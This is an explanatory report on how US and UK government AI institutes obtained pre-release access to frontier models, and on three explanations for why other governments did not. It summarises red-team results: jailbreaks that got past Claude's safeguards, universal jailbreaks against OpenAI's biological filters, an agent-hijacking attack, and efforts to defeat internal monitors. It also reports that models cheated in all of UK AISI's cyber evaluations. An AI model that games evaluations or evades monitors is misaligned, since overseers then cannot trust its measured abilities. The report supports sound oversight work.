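# Why frontier AI developers give some governments' AI institutes access before release and not others

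## What pre-release access is and which governments have had it

Pre-release access is access to an AI model that the developer gives to an outside tester before the model is generally available. The tester may be a private firm, a non-profit or a national AI institute, which is a government body that tests advanced AI models and reports on their capabilities and how well their safeguards hold. Most of the access given to governments has gone to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada have had less or later access, and China is not part of the arrangement.

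### How the institutes arose

The British government set up its AI institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park. By early February 2024, the institute had begun testing models before their release, according to the progress report in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

The American institute came out of an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023, and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In April 2024, it agreed with the British institute to test models jointly and share access to them. That August, it signed memoranda of understanding, which are usually not legally binding, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each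 company's major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the two institutes had published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Other governments followed. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and notes that the UK often helped to set them up. An international network of these bodies first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

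Both of the original institutes have since changed their names. The British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. The American one was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI. By October 2026 it had a third official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it did most of its published work as CAISI. Besides testing, it must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

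Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than CAISI. It says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### What the testers do

Britain's AI Security Institute described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024. Its staff test whether a model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack, and whether the model can act on its own in ways that limit human oversight. They also look at effects on people, such as manipulation, and try to break the model's safeguards.

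The cheapest tests are automated. The model answers a long set of questions, and a second model marks the answers against an expert-written rubric. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a task to finish alone, often a "capture the flag" challenge in which it must break into a target computer system and find a hidden item. Human specialists also probe the model by hand. The slowest studies compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only existing tools, such as internet search, to measure how much the model adds.

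A good test result does not certify a model as safe, and the institute said in 2024 that the science was not yet mature enough for that. Government testers can contribute secret knowledge that private testers lack. For example, to judge whether a model's skill at a laboratory procedure matters, a tester needs to know which steps stop would-be attackers, and the best information on that is often highly sensitive.

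### Why a test before release is worth more than one after it

If testers find a weakness before release, the developer can repair it before anyone exploits it, or hold the model back if the repair fails. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how the institute ordinarily passes its findings to the company and works with it on stronger safeguards. After release, customers may already be using a weakness by the time testers find it. The developer can still patch or withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

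Testing also takes time, so the length of the head start matters. The British institute's 2024 scheme had three tiers, with worrying results in a lighter tier leading on to a heavier one:

| Tier | What it involves | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Hand-made attempts to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
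| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

A model that sets off all three could therefore need a month or more. An institute with a few days' access can run only the automated tests, which the institute itself describes as low in accuracy and unlikely to show the most a model can do. In 2026 UK AISI found that raising the limit on the computing power an AI agent may use during a test changes the measured result, including how hard a task the agent can solve, so a test that is rushed or limited in computing power can make a model look weaker than it is.

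Some models are never released to the public, so institutes cannot wait for release to test them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement and that security experts cited them widely. Six days is less than the institute had once allowed for its lightest tier of testing from start to finish, so it had either a head start or much faster methods. An institute without special access could not have tested the model at all.

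A test before release measures only the model as it stands that week. Web search, further training or a better agent framework can later bring out abilities that the testers never saw, which is why the UK's AI Security Institute tests again after release. The release date may also be becoming less important. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". If that is right, a test shortly before launch comes late, because the developer's own staff and systems have already been running the model for some time.

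### The forms that access takes

Two institutes can both have "access" to the same model and be able to learn very different things about it.

A tester using **the ordinary interface** sends the model requests and reads the replies, as a customer would, with every refusal and misuse filter in place. This works well for testing the safeguards but poorly for testing the model's capabilities, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may or may not be able to. To find out, the tester first has to get past the safeguards, which uses up part of a short testing period.

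A developer can supply a **reduced-safeguard version** of the model, with the refusals or filters weakened, so that testers can measure the underlying ability directly. Developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). This version would also do the most harm in the wrong hands, so a developer has to trust the tester's security as well as its skill.

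Some questions require secret information, for instance about a particular weapon or a known hostile group, that officials cannot type into a company's ordinary service. CAISI's 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, with evaluators from other government agencies participating. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, which suggests that the classified work depends heavily on those agencies.

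**Internal documents and systems.** A tester may also see the developer's own test results or its safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. These let the tester check the developer's reasoning as well as the model's behaviour. Access sometimes extends to the systems around a model. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI reported on its attempts to defeat frontier companies' internal monitors.

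Each form of access exposes the developer to different risks. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, sets out these risks in an "Access–Risk Matrix" that draws on expert workshops. The paper covers only closed models, before and after deployment.

### Testing access, defensive access and ordinary access

News reports often use "early access" for arrangements with different purposes. Anthropic, for example, gave access to Mythos for two of these purposes at once.

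UK AISI had *testing access* to Mythos, and its task was to measure how dangerous the model was and report the result. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations *defensive access* to the same model so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. A bank or cybersecurity agency with defensive access can protect itself sooner, but it has no particular reason to find out whether the model would help a terrorist, and no role in judging whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. A government may therefore have cyber defenders with access to Mythos but no institute that has tested it.

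Using frontier AI for defence is a still weaker form of access. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described two trial projects in which frontier AI found over 1,000 potential weaknesses (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Officials can do this with a model that is already on sale, so the trials are not evidence of early access.

*Ordinary access after release* does not require the developer's cooperation. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. CAISI has tested several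 other Chinese models after their release, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. None of these tests implies an agreement with a Chinese developer, and an institute in any country could have done the same work with enough staff and computing power.

### Which governments have had it

Neither of the two institutes with the most access can demand it under a testing law. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* says leading companies work with the American institute "on a voluntary basis". Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on goodwill, which failed it for 17 days in the autumn of 2026. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives a legal right to inspect general-purpose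 models to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on them.

CAISI now has agreements with five developers. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI in May 2026, and its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in updated form, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. UK AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI did.

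Outsiders can see only part of what happens under these agreements, and some early tests have probably left no public record. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the United States, CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, ABC News reported. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

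The clearest evidence about other governments concerns a single model, Mythos. The Star reported in May 2026 that UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. This does not show whether other governments have had early access to less sensitive models. A cooperation agreement between institutes does not show that either has early access. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that Britain and Canada had renewed their agreement in October 2026. The agreement covers sharing information and possibly coordinating evaluations, but it does not commit any developer to hand over a model.

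| Government | Body | Legal basis for access | Agreements with developers | Best documented pre-release test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | CAISI | Voluntary agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic (2024, since updated); Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (2026) | OpenAI's o1, 2024, with UK AISI |
| UK | UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | Google DeepMind (2025); Microsoft (2026); continuing work with OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 |
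| EU | EU AI Office | AI Act | Voluntary code of practice (2025) | None for Mythos by May 2026 |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Anthropic (2025) | None for Mythos by May 2026 |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Unclear | None for Mythos by May 2026 |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Unclear | None for Mythos by May 2026 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Unclear | None for Mythos by May 2026 |
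| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules on generative AI services (2023) | Unclear | None for Mythos by May 2026 |

People have offered three main explanations for this pattern. The first is that developers give access to the institutes that test best, because those institutes send back findings the developers can use. The second is that the government with the power to help or hurt a developer sees the model first and has a say in who sees it next. The third is that security and rivalry limit access, since a dangerous model could leak from any additional tester and some of the excluded governments are competitors.

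## The view that access goes to the institutes that test best

A developer about to release a model has little time and few staff for outside testing. Every tester needs a suitable version of the model, documents about it and engineers who can answer questions. On this view, the developer picks the testers it can learn the most from, which are those that have skilled people and enough computing power and know things about threats that the company doesn't.

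Developers and institutes both describe their work together in these terms. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) praises allied governments for their "deep expertise in machine learning, national security, and metrology" (the science of measurement). It says close partnerships with organisations that have "the resources and incentives to rigorously evaluate AI systems" strengthen confidence in OpenAI's security. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) among what governments bring.

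In *Our First Year*, Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the British institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote that by November 2024 its staff could run several testing exercises at once with their own tools. They said "that's why" OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had worked with the institute.

### What each tester costs the developer

The 2025 work shows how much a developer has to do for one serious tester. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, a reduced-safeguard version of its models and its internal policy on biological misuse. It let the testers read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor users, and it switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. Its engineers built new configurations as the results came in, and the two teams met about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. Anthropic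 was in daily contact with government testers during critical phases.

A company could hardly do this for ten governments before every release. In 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

Each additional tester also has less left to find. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report flaws. A third or fourth government institute would have to find something all these people had missed. If developers reason this way, they could leave out an institute they consider competent because two others already do the same job.

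### What the two institutes can offer

UK AISI has a large budget and staff, and says it also has priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Several of its leaders come from the companies whose models it tests. Leung used to run OpenAI's governance team, and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, led research groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

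An institute's budget matters because good tests have become expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes UK AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". In its hardest cyber tests, UK AISI lets a model process up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a single attempt, and the newest models are still making progress when they reach that limit.

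CAISI has far less money but can borrow expertise from the rest of the American government. When it tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber work, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a standing group of officials from across government through which evaluators give feedback.

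Both institutes have tested extensively. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, and UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year alone. These figures don't measure early access, because both institutes also test models that are already public.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The fullest public account of pre-release testing by governments covers two long out-of-date models. The American institute, then called US AISI, and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. They shared their findings with each company before launch. They described their time with the models only as "limited" and did not publish the number of days.

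In both exercises they tested skills in biology, hacking and software development, including the development of AI itself. With Claude they tested the safeguards as well. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with several older ones:

| Test | Tester | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
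| "Apprentice-level" hacking challenges | UK | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The British hacking score for o1 comes from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The shorter summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives it as 36%. The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, and most of these differences are small. The clearest advance was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model had solved. In biology, Claude scored well below human experts on most types of question, but with the right software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

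The safeguard results were worse for the company. The American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse. The British testers "routinely" did the same with a mix of public and private methods, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

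The staff's approach to testing supports the view that skill matters. They first ran the tests on a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might make the model look weak. Then they changed the prompts and software and ran the full set. OpenAI had supplied an early version of o1 that often failed when it tried to use software tools, so for that model the testers also added ways to recover from errors, went back to the practice tasks and ran everything again. A less experienced team could easily have mistaken those failures for a lack of ability.

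The scores support this view less well. Much of the American testing used public collections of questions and challenges, which Anthropic and OpenAI could have run themselves. From that testing, the companies gained an independent check on their own work but probably not much new knowledge. They could not have done the less visible work alone. UK AISI had written 32 of its 47 hacking challenges privately, American intelligence and cyber specialists read through records of what the models did, and UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

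### The flaws found in 2025

By September 2025 the companies could give better examples. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and learned how the system worked. After the release, its testers found two previously unreported security flaws. They first thought an attacker could not use the flaws, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, the attack would have let someone control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

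UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, tightening enforcement and retraining some of its filters. The testers then attacked the new version. By the end they could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

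Anthropic had both institutes attack the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks. The institutes found several kinds of weakness, before and after release. In one case Anthropic decided that a patch would not be enough and redesigned the architecture of its safeguards.

The companies chose these examples, and they had reasons to flatter two governments whose goodwill they need. NIST (2025) confirmed the improvements, but as CAISI's parent agency it had an interest in them too. Even so, these examples are the best evidence for the view. The institutes found specific faults that the companies' own staff had missed, and the companies spent engineers' time fixing them. CAISI's attack also needed people who knew both ordinary hacking and machine learning, and few governments have many such people.

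It is weaker evidence about access *before release*, because CAISI attacked a product that was already public. OpenAI says that continuing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value" than single tests before a launch.

### The cyber tests of 2026

UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 depended on three years of preparation. Its staff began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges and then built simulated company networks. One of these, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish.

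In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over the whole simulated network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected networks that an attacker has already entered.

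Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of the same model, which took over the network in six of ten attempts and solved a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the first simulation in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

These results help to explain why a newly founded institute would struggle to be useful. Tests quickly become too easy for new models. UK AISI's main set of shorter cyber tasks includes six that take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time even with a tight limit on computing power. Tests that a model always passes cannot measure how much better the next model is, and the institute is now building networks with active defences. Its staff also found in July 2026 that models had cheated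 in every one of its cyber evaluations, so a tester who only collects scores may report a success that the model achieved by cheating.

### Does skill bring access, or access skill?

An institute that never sees unreleased models cannot practise testing them, so some of the skill that developers praise may come from the access they gave.

Anthropic supplies the best evidence for this. It found that deeper access "enables more sophisticated vulnerability discovery" and that long collaboration lets outside teams "develop deep system expertise". The government testers it worked with could start with an unprotected model, learn to attack it and work up to stronger defences, watching the filter's scores change as they went. OpenAI says inside knowledge helped UK AISI expose failures that outsiders would have found much harder to reach. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to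 improve model security* calls this in-depth access "necessary" for the work, and the institute's website lists pre-release access among its resources, alongside its budget and computers.

If access builds skill, early differences between institutes will grow. The institutes that developers chose first get better with each model, and the developers can then truthfully say that they work with the best testers. This reasoning can become circular. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the US federal government, rather than individual states, should lead frontier testing because the work needs "technical expertise, resources, and access that no state can fully replicate". But states lack access because developers have not given them any, so that lack cannot justify continuing to withhold it.

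An excluded institute can still learn a lot from models already on sale, and it can test them with Inspect, software that UK AISI uses for its own tests and gives away. It can also download open-weight models and remove their safeguards itself. In 2026 UK AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. An institute in Tokyo or Ottawa could therefore learn to measure dangerous abilities on models less than a year behind the best, but it could not learn to attack safeguards that exist only inside a company.

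Defenders of the view can reply that the British institute hired its people and built its tests before it had regular access. The dates bear this out only in part:

- **2023.** The heads of leading AI companies promised the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, early access to their models. The task force that would become UK AISI was a month old, according to Time magazine.
- **July 2023.** The task force was making its first hires, recalls its chair, Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*.
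- **November 2023.** At the Bletchley Park summit, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release. UK AISI began its evaluations that month.
- **February 2024.** The institute had 23 technical researchers and more than 20 partner organisations. It announced that it had begun testing models from "leading AI companies" before release.
- **March 2024.** Anthropic released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it first. Politico then reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute early access, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.
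- **May 2024.** With more than 30 technical researchers, the institute published its first technical results. They came from models that were already public, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*.
- **June 2024.** Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet after a pre-release test by the institute, as Clark confirmed in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

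Before access became regular, the institute had staff, partners and working tests, and it practised on public models. Politico's account may be incomplete, since Hogarth had already written of "companies" in the plural and early tests are often secret. But Anthropic released one model without a British test and gave the institute the next one about three months later.

However, the companies promised the prime minister access before all of this, when he was preparing to host a summit and his task force had no record of testing anything. Skill at testing therefore cannot explain the promise. It may explain why they later kept it, because a government with nobody to run the tests could not have used the access. But Anthropic may have changed its practice either because the institute had improved or because public criticism of the broken promise had become embarrassing, and the dates fit both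 explanations.

The American case fits the view less well. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the US institute in August 2024, almost three months before it published its first pre-release test. CAISI now has agreements with five developers on a fraction of the British institute's budget. The expertise of other agencies makes up some of the difference, but the commerce secretary has also made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, according to NIST, and no foreign institute can earn that position. An American company that wants to work with the federal government on testing has to go through CAISI, whether or not CAISI's testers are the best available.

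Skill therefore looks more like a requirement for using access than a way to secure it. OpenAI's praise was for "allied" governments, and whether a government is allied does not depend on its institute's technical skill. UK AISI also lost early access for a time in autumn 2026, despite its staff and test record.

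## The view that access goes to the government with power over the developer

The leading Western AI developers are American companies. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to Google. People who think this explains who gets access reason roughly as follows:

1. The US government can help or hurt these developers in ways no other government can. It can buy their models or stop its agencies from using them, and it can forbid the companies to serve foreigners.
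2. A developer knows this when American officials ask it to sign a "voluntary" agreement. It therefore has strong reasons to sign, whether or not the officials are good at testing.
3. Other governments have less to offer and less to threaten. They get access when the developer sees some advantage in it and Washington does not object.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives the fullest statement of the view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the administration now decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which calls the arrangement "de facto involuntary licensing". Both papers are mainly about releases in the American market, so the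 third step needs separate evidence.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The first American agreements, memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, carried no penalty for breaking them. But the government had some legal power over developers, because President Biden's 2023 executive order required them to submit the results of their own safety tests, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*.

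The companies also had a reason to want a federal agreement. That same week, California's legislature passed SB-1047, an AI safety bill with real penalties, which OpenAI and Google had criticised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the federal agreement, writing that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which TechRepublic read as a criticism of the bill. Only the federal government could provide a national alternative to state rules, so its power over the companies in 2024 came partly from what it could offer them.

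President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but the two companies kept working with the government's testers, so a legal duty to report cannot explain their continued cooperation.

In early 2026, the US government showed how much it could hurt Anthropic. After talks about how the Pentagon could use the company's models in classified settings broke down, the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) notes that this label is usually for foreign adversaries. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. By May, however, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the label and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).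 Because the government wanted those models, Anthropic had some power too.

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, a day after news broke that the White House was considering an order to vet all new models. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans the week before. One option was a formal government review. Some officials wanted a milder system that would let the government see models first but not block them. A company that expected compulsory review had good reason to sign a voluntary agreement. The timing does not prove that this was why the companies signed, since they had probably been negotiating for longer than a week.

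CAISI renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match instructions from the commerce secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan. According to NIST, one purpose of the agreements is to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Developers are therefore helping the US government track its rivals as well as find dangers.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, instead concludes from these agreements that the government can get what it needs without coercion, because Anthropic and OpenAI had offered their models for testing since 2024 and other companies had now joined them.

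### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed the order on 2 June, after weeks of argument inside the administration about how strict it should be. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework, which would work like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model".
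2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Officials first planned a 90-day window, and the shorter one helped win over the industry. The 30-day window ends when the trusted partners get the model, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains, though news reports often said it ended at public release. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before it is released publicly, so the government could have it for much longer than 30 days before the public does.

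The order does not define a trusted partner or mention foreign governments. UK AISI could in principle be a trusted partner, but a developer in the framework would have to agree that with American officials. The order also does not name CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and the Commerce Department only advises, through NIST. A developer that joins has to work with the agencies the president picked, even if it would rather have stayed with CAISI.

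The scheme is formally voluntary. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026), the White House also denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models. Trump could not lawfully have made the scheme compulsory without a statute authorising it, and the order cites none.

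Lawyers still expected companies to face pressure to join. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form". A legal note on Mondaq warned that joining might prove nearly mandatory, because a company that stayed out would risk national-security scrutiny and reputational damage.

Just Security puts more weight on what the developers gain. The largest companies have staked billions of dollars on AI and want the government to protect their position. By working with it, they help write the rules, get a say in who receives new technology early and "borrow the legitimacy of the state". If that is right, developers share models with Washington largely because the partnership is good for business. The government's power still attracts them, since a government that could not protect their position would have much less to offer.

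### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government compelled Anthropic to restrict access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It issued a directive under export controls, the rules by which a government can forbid giving a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

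The letter did not detail the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. The government had described the jailbreak only verbally, and it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

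The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

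In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick warned that he could bring the restrictions back if the company broke its commitments. He said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

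The Center for American Progress treats the directive as an implicit threat to every developer and accuses the administration of punishing companies that do not comply with its requests. But American officials and UK AISI had both helped attack the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable in the weeks before launch, so it is hard to see the directive as a punishment for refusing early access. Giving early access also did not protect Anthropic from the directive. The Center concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

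The settlement is better evidence for the view, because Anthropic promised to cooperate on future models with a department that had just taken its best products off the market and could do so again. Any access that comes from that promise is hard to call voluntary.

The directive also showed that Washington could cut off other governments' access to a model. Its wording covered the foreign staff of UK AISI and every other institute abroad, and it affected ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". A European government could ban Fable at home but could not cut off Americans' access to it.

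### GPT-5.6 and the lists of trusted partners

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Lutnick discussed the model with Altman on 24 June and wanted to make sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

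OpenAI agreed, opening a limited preview on 26 June and telling the government who the partners were. Altman wrote to his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day.

OpenAI may have had reasons besides fear. It was already working with officials on the release before the directive against Anthropic, and a source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. But OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor, and there was no published rule it could follow to avoid the same treatment. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that even the administration did not seem to know what standards a company had to meet. When nobody knows the rules, the safest course for a developer is to show officials everything early. Google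 announced on 21 July that it had also given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

In mid-July the White House launched a programme that might give it more control over who else gets access to a model. *Gold Eagle* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the programme as a clearinghouse to pool and rank software flaws in critical infrastructure and coordinate repairs. CNBC then reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that companies would need government approval for their lists of early users. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of Project Glasswing and Daybreak, their respective early-access programmes, themselves, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

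According to The Next Web, a White House official told CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and that the administration gives no "approvals for AI releases". This does not quite contradict CNBC's report, because officials could approve a list of early users without approving the public release. The executive order limits the clearinghouse to finding and repairing flaws. A different part of the order provides for the joint choice of partners, and if CNBC's sources are right, officials have turned this into a veto. The Information's September article *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that companies found the system hard to follow.

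The reported lists mainly concern defensive access for companies. They show that the US government wants a say in who gets a model early, but not that it has used that say against a foreign testing institute.

### A secret framework for closed models

On 4 August, officials met Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies to review a draft of the framework the order called for. The White House decided to show the draft only to companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology.

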